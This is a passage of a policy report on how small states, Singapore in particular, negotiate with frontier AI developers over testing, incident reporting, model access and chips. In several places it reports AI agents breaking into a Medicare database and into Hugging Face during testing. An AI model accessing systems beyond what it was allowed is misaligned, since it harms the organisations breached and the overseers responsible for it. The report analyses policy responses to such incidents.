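Aviation shows what a stronger arrangement could look like. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026), the minister says Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but has to care how safely they build aircraft, because millions of people pass through its airport. The comparison is apt, but Singapore has rights in aviation that it lacks in AI. Under international civil aviation rules, the state where an airliner crashes opens the investigation, wherever the manufacturer is based. No equivalent treaty lets a state demand a developer's logs when an AI agent breaks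 into a ministry's server.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. A small state in the EU can also benefit from the EU's AI Act.

| Source of the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | What a foreign government can expect |
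|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No right to the report |
| New York, RAISE Act | The state of New York | 72 hours | No right to the report |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | A member state may receive the report; others have no right to it |
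| OpenAI's promise to Australia | The parties affected by a breach | Immediately | Notice, if OpenAI keeps its word |

California's reporting law probably did not cover the Medicare breach. It applies to loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads unpublished health statistics does not clearly fit any of these. If the law's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by about 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen in mid-August.

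Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's state government. California can pass reports on to the US government and its own agencies, but the law doesn't require it to tell the country where the harm occurred. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. Foreign governments can read the annual summary that the state must publish from 2027, but it will leave out the companies' names.

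Small states may still benefit indirectly from rules that require AI companies to report incidents within days. To comply, a company needs staff who look for incidents and record them, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew. American officials who receive a report could also choose to warn an ally. A small state's embassy in Washington can ask for such warnings in advance, but whether it gets them depends on the developer's home government.

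### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the most prominent recent attempt to get such promises from several companies at once. Official versions list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, with the declaration still open to new endorsements. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

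Four of these nine states (Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone) have fewer than ten million people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration therefore includes two of the three leading American developers, but no government that can give them orders.

Developers commit to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with the British institute can continue to do so, and nothing in this wording requires it to include Norway or Sierra Leone in testing.

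The declaration's section on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting about serious cyber incidents and loss of control over AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and don't say who must tell whom. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Finnish health database, nothing in the declaration would entitle Finland to be notified.

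Two other promises are more useful. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which is when the Medicare breach happened. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, with a public repository. States that cannot test models themselves would gain most from the published findings, provided that companies do not treat every embarrassing result as sensitive.

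The declaration also sets no shared level of danger at which every signatory would have to stop. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. That criticism is fair, but a small state gave up little by signing and can now quote the companies' own words to them when it asks for a test result or an emergency contact.

### Has a small state changed a developer's conduct?

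There seems to be no well-documented case of a small state changing a frontier developer's safety practice, meaning how the company trains, tests, guards or releases its models. Denmark's published results do not include one. Teo acknowledged in May that smaller countries "may not individually shape global AI development", but argued that together they can influence standards.

Estonia's learning app comes closest to an exception. OpenAI accepted the country's conditions on students' data and on helping students in distress. These protections matter to the students who use the app, but they apply to only one product in one country, and Estonia got them as a partner helping to build the app.

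Australia got more general commitments, but even there it is hard to tell how much Australian pressure contributed. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July, OpenAI had begun reviewing their past behaviour before Australia knew that anything had happened. OpenAI promised immediate notice only after the prime minister had complained in public, the press had covered the story for days and parliament had called a hearing. The company also planned to have a large data centre in Sydney and risked losing public goodwill. A country of one million could hold the same kind of hearing, but the company might send someone more junior or respond only by letter.

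Small states may still benefit from what Australia obtained. Kwon promised immediate notice and did not limit the promise to Australians, so if OpenAI keeps it, a ministry in Malta or Iceland should hear about a breach within days, without negotiating anything. Either government could write to OpenAI now, name an official to notify, and ask the company to confirm in writing that the promise covers its country.

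## What has Singapore obtained?

Singapore has tried almost every approach a small state can take with AI developers: joint testing, memorandums, state investment and meetings between ministers and executives. Its ministers answer questions about these dealings in parliament, so outsiders can check much of what Singapore has got in return.

### From joint testing to Mythos

Singapore's relationship with Anthropic began with safety work, which Singaporean institutions have done with the company since 2023, according to *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety pact* (Young and Yeo, 2026). One project was a red-teaming exercise, in which testers tried to make a model give harmful answers in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, the country's four official languages.

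Singapore got the cooperation because it had people who could test a model in Malay and Tamil, and public bodies willing to organise them. Investment was not the reason, since GIC, the state investor, first bought shares in Anthropic in September 2025, about two years after this work began.

Three years of cooperation did not bring access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 5 May 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government did not have the model and knew of no local bank that did. He added that Singapore does not assume it will get early access to every frontier model.

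Tan acknowledged that the government could not test Mythos, so officials had to judge the model's danger from other evidence. According to MDDI, the digital ministry, they used published evaluations, regular contact with AI laboratories and intelligence about attackers. They were also working with partners who had access to Mythos. None of this could show which flaws the model would find in Singapore's own systems.

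Singapore had obtained enough to act on. The Cyber Security Agency planned to write that day to the boards of all companies and agencies that run critical infrastructure, telling them to review their defences. The financial regulator had already called in the heads of the big banks. Tan advised keeping a list of every system, installing fixes faster and monitoring continuously, which makes sense against any capable model. The government was also building its own AI tools for finding flaws so that it wouldn't depend on one outside supplier.

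### OpenAI, Microsoft and the US order

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced an agreement with OpenAI on 20 May in *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). The ministry puts OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million. The main project is an applied AI laboratory, OpenAI's first outside the United States, which is to grow to more than 200 jobs in the next few years. The jobs are for technical specialists and "forward-deployed engineers", who work with a customer's staff to adapt OpenAI's models to the customer's needs.

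OpenAI gave no timeframe for the money, according to EDB, the Economic Development Board. The ministry's announcement has no breakdown either, but a rough calculation is possible:

S$300 million ÷ 200 jobs = S$1.5 million per job

At an assumed cost of S$300,000 a year for each engineer, the commitment would pay for the engineers for five years. Much of it may therefore be OpenAI's own payroll, for staff who help Singaporean organisations use OpenAI's products. A country that wants its companies to make better use of AI still gains from this, but OpenAI might have spent some of the money anyway to win customers.

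The rest of the agreement covers training for engineers and teachers, support for start-ups and small businesses, and new applications for public services. The announcement contains nothing on early access to models, future prices or safety testing. According to EDB, Singapore also expanded its work with Google through a National AI Partnership, which gave it formal ties to two of the three leading American developers.

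IMDA, the media and technology regulator, signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June that covered testing. Lee reports that IMDA said earlier access lets "trusted partners" strengthen their defences, and the regulator presumably hoped to become such a partner. Microsoft had signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes, so Singapore obtained a form of cooperation that larger states already had.

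Later that day the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. Tiong, the opposition member, filed a three-part question asking whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier models, how the government would secure it if so, and how far behind the frontier the country could safely be if not.

MDDI replied in writing on 7 July that most uses did not need a frontier model, and that Singapore should "be realistic" and make the most of what it could still get. It would use several providers and argue in international forums for an open AI ecosystem.

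The ministry did not say what lag would be acceptable. A government has some reason to keep that figure secret, because a developer could use it to work out how badly the country needs its product. But officials need a figure for their own planning, and the lag they accept should be shorter for cyber defence than for office work.

In August another member asked about reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyber attacks on their own. MDDI (2026) referred the member to Tan's answer of 5 May, in which Tan had said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run a whole attack campaign, though it was only a matter of time. OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face by accident during testing. This was not a criminal campaign, but parliament could reasonably have expected a new answer.

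### The Anthropic agreement of October

By the autumn Singapore was asking developers for information as well as models. At the Singapore International Cyber Week conference on 13 October, K. Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, said he had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that he mainly asked for immediate transparency, so that governments know in real time what has happened, and also for early warning of incidents.

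Shanmugam admitted that countries now depend on these companies and have to work with them. He also compared the strongest AI security tools to powerful weapons and defended limits on who may use them. That defence made it hard for Singapore to object in principle to restricted releases, even though it had been left out of one in April.

The next day MDDI signed an MOU with Anthropic, which opened its Singapore office at the same time. Co-founder Benjamin Mann signed for the company, and Chng Kai Fong, the ministry's permanent secretary, signed for the government. The MOU covers safety and evaluation, research on AI's economic effects, and the use of AI by businesses and public bodies.

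*Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Singapore plan technical exchanges on safety, covering model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release. Singapore's testers will therefore presumably work on test methods and on models that are already for sale. They may also face limits on what they can publish. Constantin writes that this question is unsettled for outside evaluators, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought control over it.

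Sellitto partly answered Shanmugam's request, saying Anthropic would share information about incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can". This leaves the company to decide what is responsible. Singapore could ask for the firmer standard of notice within days, which Anthropic had given the Australian inquiry eight days earlier.

Singapore's public sector was already using AI widely before the MOU. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, use Claude Code. Singapore is therefore a substantial customer of Anthropic, but it does not rely on Anthropic alone. According to the Singapore Government's *NAIS update*, an account of its AI strategy, more than 73,000 public officers use Pair, the government's own secure assistant, every month.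 OpenAI helped build a chatbot that directs citizens to public services.

Mann also said Anthropic was working as fast as it could to bring its frontier models "on soil", but gave no date.

The office is commercial for now. On opening day it had 12 vacancies in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, and the company declined to say how many people it planned to employ. Young and Yeo report that it has no current plans for a research operation.

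### The chip rule of November

A month later Singapore had a more serious problem with Washington. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence. Singapore is the only small state among the five. According to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026), the rule also covers re-exports and transfers within each country. A company that already has such chips in Singapore may therefore need a licence to pass them to another company there.

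*S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the department's reason was a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The department feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through these countries, or using them remotely in data centres there. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, while only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained this suspicious-looking gap by saying that sellers send most chips recorded as sales to Singapore straight to their final destination, without the chips ever entering the country.

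Critics accuse Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, of buying Nvidia chips and rerouting them to China. Singapore and the United States had both investigated the company, but they did not always work well together. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its inquiries (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*).

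When the rule came out, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in San Francisco for a conference. On 17 November she told the audience and reporters that Singapore would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all depend on such chips, were still expanding in Singapore. The same day she met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, as his government had done at Megaspeed in June 2025.

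Few small states could have arranged that meeting within a day or so, but it produced no exemption. Singapore's earlier cooperation had not kept it off the list either, and it needed a licence to import chips eleven months after joining Pax Silica, a group meant to secure their supply. Chng, who later signed the Anthropic MOU, had represented Singapore at the Washington summit that agreed the Pax Silica declaration (MDDI, 2025).

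The rule could also delay Anthropic's plan to host its models in Singapore, since any new servers would need chips that now require an American licence. Anthropic has its own reason to help with the application, but the Commerce Department decides whether to grant the licence.

### What Singapore sought and what it got

| Aim | Promise | Delivered by early December 2026 | Refused or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
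| Early access to new models | None | None known | Anthropic gives no priority before commercial release |
| Safety testing | Exchanges with Anthropic; joint work on test methods with Microsoft | Red-teaming in four languages; a training session with Anthropic in October | No announced right to test unreleased models |
| Prompt information about incidents | Anthropic will share it as quickly as it "responsibly" can | No known case yet | No deadline |
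| Investment and technical jobs | More than S$300 million and over 200 jobs from OpenAI | OpenAI has started its laboratory | No timeframe for the money |
| In-country hosting | Anthropic is working on it | None announced | No date |
| AI in public services | Training and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic | Claude Code at GovTech; a citizens' chatbot built with OpenAI | No known refusal |
| Advanced chips, from the US government | Talks on practical arrangements | No exemption announced | Companies still need licences |

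It may be too strong to say that Singapore was refused early access. The government has not said whether it asked Anthropic for priority and failed to get it, or never asked. Other states would learn more from a failed request than from the absence of one, but both the government and Anthropic have reasons not to disclose which happened.

Of Tiong's four proposals, Singapore has come closest to achieving the one on technical offices. OpenAI's laboratory employs engineers, and Google DeepMind has a base in the city. But most of the new technical jobs at OpenAI involve applying models, and Anthropic has so far advertised the kind of office that Tiong hoped to avoid. The speech can't have done much to bring about the laboratory, because OpenAI signed two weeks later and must have been negotiating for some time.

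Singapore has made less progress in getting its people into frontier research. OpenAI will run a boot camp for mid-career software engineers, which may help some of them get jobs at the company. But it will train them to build systems with existing models, while Tiong had in mind the researchers who develop new ones.

Singapore has no national bulk licence for AI agents. When Tiong spoke, the government already offered six months of free premium AI tools to people who enrolled in selected courses. Tiong objected that the scheme left out everyone else and probably did not cover agents. As long as prices keep falling, the government has little reason to commit to a large purchase.

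The proposal to trade infrastructure for access has produced no visible results. None of the announced agreements makes land, electricity or investment conditional on the supply of models, and GIC's data-centre venture with Anthropic will start in the United States. The Online Citizen reports Tiong's complaint that the government's economic strategy review, published on 13 May, includes plans for reserves and alternative suppliers for energy and food but not for access to AI. The July promise to use several providers addresses part of this complaint, but it would not help much if Washington restricted all the American developers at once.

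### Diplomacy, wealth and location

Singapore would probably have got an Anthropic office without any diplomacy. In *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (Ang, 2026), the company's international director calls the office "a natural next step" because Singaporeans use Claude so much. By Anthropic's own figures, Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use relative to population, at nearly six times the expected level. Koh reports that the company also cited the country's technical talent, its research institutions and the government's years of work on testing models. Of these reasons, only the testing work owes much to AI policy.

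The MOU was not a special favour to Singapore. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a similar agreement with South Korea, a larger state. That agreement includes safety tests in Korean with the country's AI safety institute and an exchange of information about cyber threats. Australia also has an Anthropic office and an MOU. Such agreements seem to be part of how Anthropic enters important markets, and a state that the company does not consider important may find it much harder to get one.

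More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026). To attract them, officials courted the biggest laboratories abroad, assigned people to help newcomers settle in, and used the Formula One race in October to entertain founders, several of whom left with plans for an office. The government had attracted banks, chip makers and biotech companies in the same way. This investment promotion is skilled, but it also depends on Singapore's advantages as a location. Companies come to sell to the rest of Asia, and both American and Chinese ones can operate there.

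Singapore is useful to companies because other countries' goods and payments pass through it. Washington looks for smugglers in such places, which is how Singapore got onto the chip list. AI models could come under similar scrutiny. Constantin cites The Next Web's earlier reporting that OpenAI and Google were selling advanced AI to Singapore-registered branches of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all three of which are on a Pentagon list. Anthropic refuses to sell to such customers and has asked Washington for broader controls. Singapore's largest suppliers therefore disagree about how open the city should be, and a government that wants to keep all of them may eventually have to choose between them.

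The early safety work looks most like a result of sustained engagement. It started before Singapore's funds had invested in Anthropic, it cost little, and it gave the company a practical reason to come back. The quick meeting with Kessler is the other good example because it relied on existing contacts between the two governments. Neither has yet given Singapore a model or chip it could not have obtained otherwise.

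A poorer small state can copy the language testing on a modest scale, with a university department and ten or twenty native speakers. Its cyber security agency can do as Singapore did in May and read the published evaluations, talk to a security company that has access, and then write to the operators of power grids and hospitals. The agency can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is open to any organisation. Sellitto's promise about incidents applied to governments generally, including those of poorer states.

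Another small state cannot copy the S$300 million, the regional headquarters or the thousands of officials who already use AI tools at work. A finance minister who offers tax breaks to attract a similar laboratory may give up revenue and get a small sales office. Sending someone to Singapore International Cyber Week would be cheaper, and ministers from other countries and the developers' senior staff are in the same building there for several days.

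## What can a small state do together with others, or without the developers?

A small state without Singapore's money and location can still join with other states, so that developers deal with one large customer instead of many small ones. It can also find ways to depend less on the developers.

### Groups that already exist

The European Union is the only bloc with small member states that imposes binding safety duties on developers. Scholars disagree about whether its rules help anyone outside the EU, and Schwab and colleagues set out both positions. After the EU passed its data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for processing personal data and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Sceptics say AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Others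 reply that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, which a developer would be unlikely to build for Europe alone.

If the safeguards are built into the model, a small state outside the EU gets them without asking. If the difference is in the documents, the state can ask the developer for those it has already produced for Europe.

Most other groups exchange experience. Denmark and Australia lead a global network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its yearly retreat, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The idea of a digital branch of the Forum of Small States dates from 2022. Singapore and Rwanda launched the branch's AI playbook at the UN in September 2024, allAfrica reported. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* describes the playbook as an anthology of members' practices and lists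 problems that small states share, such as small home markets and a shortage of experts.

A playbook spreads know-how but doesn't make any state's market bigger. The forum could also collect the agreements its members have signed with developers, with prices blacked out if necessary. A ministry in Fiji could then read the terms Estonia got on student data and know what to ask for.

African states have had little part in writing international AI rules. Schwab and colleagues note that none was among the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention. Kenya has a special envoy on technology, and *Rethinking Foreign Policy* credits this approach with giving it direct access to the companies. Maharaj, who wrote the paper and heads the UN's technology bank for the poorest countries, wants small island states, which are much smaller than Kenya, to have dedicated teams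 too. A Pacific state with a dozen diplomats can't spare a team, but five or six such states could share an envoy.

ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has small members such as Singapore, Brunei and Laos. *Programmable Sovereignty* treats ASEAN's digital economy framework as a precedent for states that pool computing power and divide AI work among themselves. However, agreeing on common rules for digital trade is a much smaller step than buying chips together.

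Larger states also form their own groups. In November, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden set up an AI defence centre to share good practice and anticipate advances (The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026)). All five have more than ten million people, but the centre says it seeks global cooperation, so a small state could ask to take part.

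### Buying and testing together

The simplest proposal is for states to buy from developers as a group. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, says that states can pool their buying power only if they agree on common standards for procuring and deploying AI. This is tedious because the members need the same rules on data storage, the same security certificates and roughly the same contract. Otherwise the developer still has to meet each state's demands separately.

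Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that governments make binding, reciprocal commitments on public procurement. Suppliers would gain steady first customers and revenue they could borrow against. These commitments won't get anyone a better price from Anthropic until those suppliers are good enough to be an alternative.

States can share testing more easily than buying, because one state's results are just as useful to another. They already did this in Singapore's joint testing exercise, which covered ten languages. If each institute tested its own language and published the results in a common format, a developer could deal with all the institutes through one contact, and would have more reason to work with the group than with any single member. Chatham House draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, in which states were stronger when they acted together.

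### The third stack

A stack is the layers that an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The United States and China each have one, so one built by a coalition would be the third. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) says Europe should lead the effort, which it calls "a formidable undertaking". geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that no country except the United States and China can control every layer, so the alternative should rest on models that anyone may use, study and change.

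*Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) presents Cohere's deal with the German company Aleph Alpha as part of a search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. But Cohere's models are below the frontier.

Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* goes further and proposes that countries train advanced models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But researchers' birthplaces are weak evidence of where they would move, and the leading laboratories can offer them far more computing power than a multinational project could.

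Small states have achieved the most with Apertus, an open model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how laboratories and cloud providers pooled computing power to offer it free worldwide. The Dhaka Courier version of the article lists hosts that include organisations in Switzerland, Austria, Norway and Singapore. Apertus is not a frontier model, but it shows that small states can run a shared service without first negotiating a treaty.

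Even a successful third stack would need foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported processors each, and that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. One American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000 processors, more than all the planned gigafactories combined.

### Why coalitions break up

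A coalition has a collective-action problem, meaning that each member can gain by doing something that leaves the group as a whole worse off. Suppose ten states negotiate together and a joint contract would save each of them 10, at a cost to the developer of 100. The developer offers three of them separate deals worth 15 each. They accept, the remaining seven are too few to get anything, and the developer has given up much less:

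3 × 15 = 45, instead of 10 × 10 = 100

Each of the three has gained 5 by leaving, and each of the seven has lost 10. The developer may not need to offer 15, because a state that expects the others to leave will accept almost any offer, since it gets nothing if the coalition breaks.

The developer's home government can make such offers too. According to the Stanford FSI memo, Washington might see an independent stack as a challenge to US national security and use bilateral deals to prevent it. It could offer a chip licence, for example, which Singapore would now find hard to refuse. The memo also warns that a state may be able to use its leverage only once, because the companies will then reduce their dependence on that state.

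Members can protect themselves by promising one another to sign only terms that are open to the whole group. In the example, an offer of 15 would then cost the developer 150, so it would prefer the joint contract. Unlike a developer's promise, the members' promise can be a treaty, because all the parties are states. The EU set a precedent in 2020, when its members agreed not to negotiate separately with the vaccine makers that the Commission was dealing with on their behalf.

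Small groups are easier to hold together. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends partnerships among states that trust one another and have complementary strengths. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania would quickly notice if one of them made a separate deal, but together they have only about six million people.

### Why almost no state can train a frontier model

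Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training unrealistic for states that start with little or no AI industry. They collect these estimates:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One developer's training programme in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| One frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

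The cost of a frontier model's final training run has also grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a state that caught up this year would have to spend 14 to 43 times as much three years later to keep up. Growth may slow as power, capital and data run short. Even then, the state would need researchers with know-how that the leading laboratories have built up over years.

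Even the United Kingdom, a larger state with a strong research base, has a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, that uses only about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses some 25 to 35 times as much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Replicating an older model gets cheaper over time because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be replicated for a few million in 2026. But a state can download a comparable model for free. It would have a good reason to train its own if existing models neglect its language, or if it needs to know exactly what went into the training data.

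### Access guarantees and control over where models run

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy, in which each measure limits the damage if another fails. The first layer is a set of guarantees that the developers' home government will publish its criteria for restrictions, consult beforehand, exempt allies and provide remedies if access stops. Governments already arrange such guarantees for energy and defence supplies.

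They also explain why such guarantees may not be enough. The United States could deny others access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The Stanford FSI memo adds that many countries do not trust American assurances. It also says it is unclear what a state without minerals, energy or valuable data could offer in return for assurances, and many small states have none of these.

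The next layer is control over where models run. A state buys or rents computers on its own territory for its most sensitive work, such as health records or the power grid's control systems. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. For especially large models the hardware has to be substantial. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At the prices implied by the estimate for a large cluster, $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, that comes to:

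64 × $30,000 = $1.9 million, or 64 × $50,000 = $3.2 million

This pays for one copy of the model and a limited number of users, without electricity, staff or spare machines.

For important services, Woodward and Rogoyski advise using two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Following this advice literally would mean using one American and one Chinese supplier, which Washington may hold against a country. Two American suppliers and a downloaded open-weight model are politically safer, but a single US order could stop both suppliers. The country would then depend on the fallback, and it can only be sure the fallback works by switching to it regularly, perhaps for a day every few months.

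Local computers alone don't end dependence on foreign companies. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that leaves an American cloud service for a national data centre with American chips has mostly shifted its dependence from the cloud provider to the chip supplier.

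### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026.

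The gap is wider in cyber security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

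A lag of three months costs almost nothing in some work and a lot in other work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models in late summer, mostly with results from the developers' own tests:

| Use | Open compared with closed models | What a ministry loses |
|---|---|---|
| Website code | Kimi K3 led most categories | Nothing |
| Running commands on a computer | 88.3 against 88.8 | Almost nothing |
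| Expert office work | Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points | Some quality in reports and analysis |
| Finding several facts in very long documents | 41 percent for an open model, 89 for a closed one | Reliability in searches of large case files |

A lead of 92 points in Elo, a rating system from chess, means that judges would prefer the stronger model's work in only about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, and much of the work in a tax or licensing office is of this kind.

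In cyber defence, the disadvantage of relying on downloadable models depends on the attacker. Criminals can download the same models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A defender can use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws. Against a foreign intelligence service with a closed model, however, the defender would be half a year behind, which is the security deficit that Leicht warns importers about.

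Many organisations struggle more with running open models than with their quality. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 percent named computing costs as a challenge and only 17 percent named weak performance. A small state that plans to rely on downloaded models should therefore hire engineers before focusing on small differences in benchmark scores.

### Dependence on Chinese weights

According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, had open weights in August, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Beijing can withhold only future versions. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

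The models' safeguards are also weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or risky biology tasks it was given. A ministry can put its own filters around a model for its staff, but not for others who download it.

The US government can also interfere with the use of open-weight models. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies publicly defended open models. By September, according to Mozilla, the government had decided against a ban. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves, because a download site can shut down as easily as a developer's service.

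Ergo avoids the dependence on China but is about three months further behind. Ukraine, a larger state, built its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma, according to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. With either choice, a state has to wait for an American company to publish the next version.

### Regional capacity, talent and basic cyber defence

Several small states can share computers that none of them could afford alone, as European countries do through EuroHPC. The members have to agree in advance who may use the machines in a crisis, because if the US government cut off a closed model, every member would need them at the same time.

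Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing models and training people costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than ten million. Woodward and Rogoyski also want states to give engineers reasons to stay in the country. Tiong instead proposes getting Singaporeans into frontier laboratories, which would take them abroad, though some may come back with knowledge that no local employer could have taught them.

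Their last layer, basic cyber defence, has the best return. They write that a pound spent on the security of essential services "almost certainly buys more protection today" than one spent on training a model. The AI-assisted attacks they reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. The Firefox test makes it more urgent to patch quickly, because an attacker can study a fix as soon as it is public.

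### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a set of servers abroad under the legal protection of the state that owns the data. Estonia created the first one in Luxembourg, to keep copies of critical data and systems in case those at home were destroyed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls this original form a data embassy.

Estonia's servers in Luxembourg are not in a diplomatic mission, so the Vienna Convention does not automatically cover them. The two countries signed an agreement to treat the servers in the spirit of the convention. Luxembourg guarantees that it will not interfere and that the site will stay secure and accessible. Estonia controls the encryption and decides who may use the systems. Monaco has a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

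The Tony Blair Institute describes four levels of ambition for a state using computing infrastructure abroad. The first, storing backups there, is the only one that is well established. The other three are restarting the state's systems there, keeping public services running from there, and using foreign computing power and AI that the state lacks at home.

At the fourth level, the host can no longer guarantee the most important thing, that the developer will keep licensing and updating the model. Suppose Estonia ran a developer's closed model in Luxembourg. Luxembourg could keep its police out of the server room, but it could not stop the US government from ordering the developer to withdraw the licence or the updates. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a host's legal guarantees may not cover embargoes, a supplier's decisions or the allocation of computing power.

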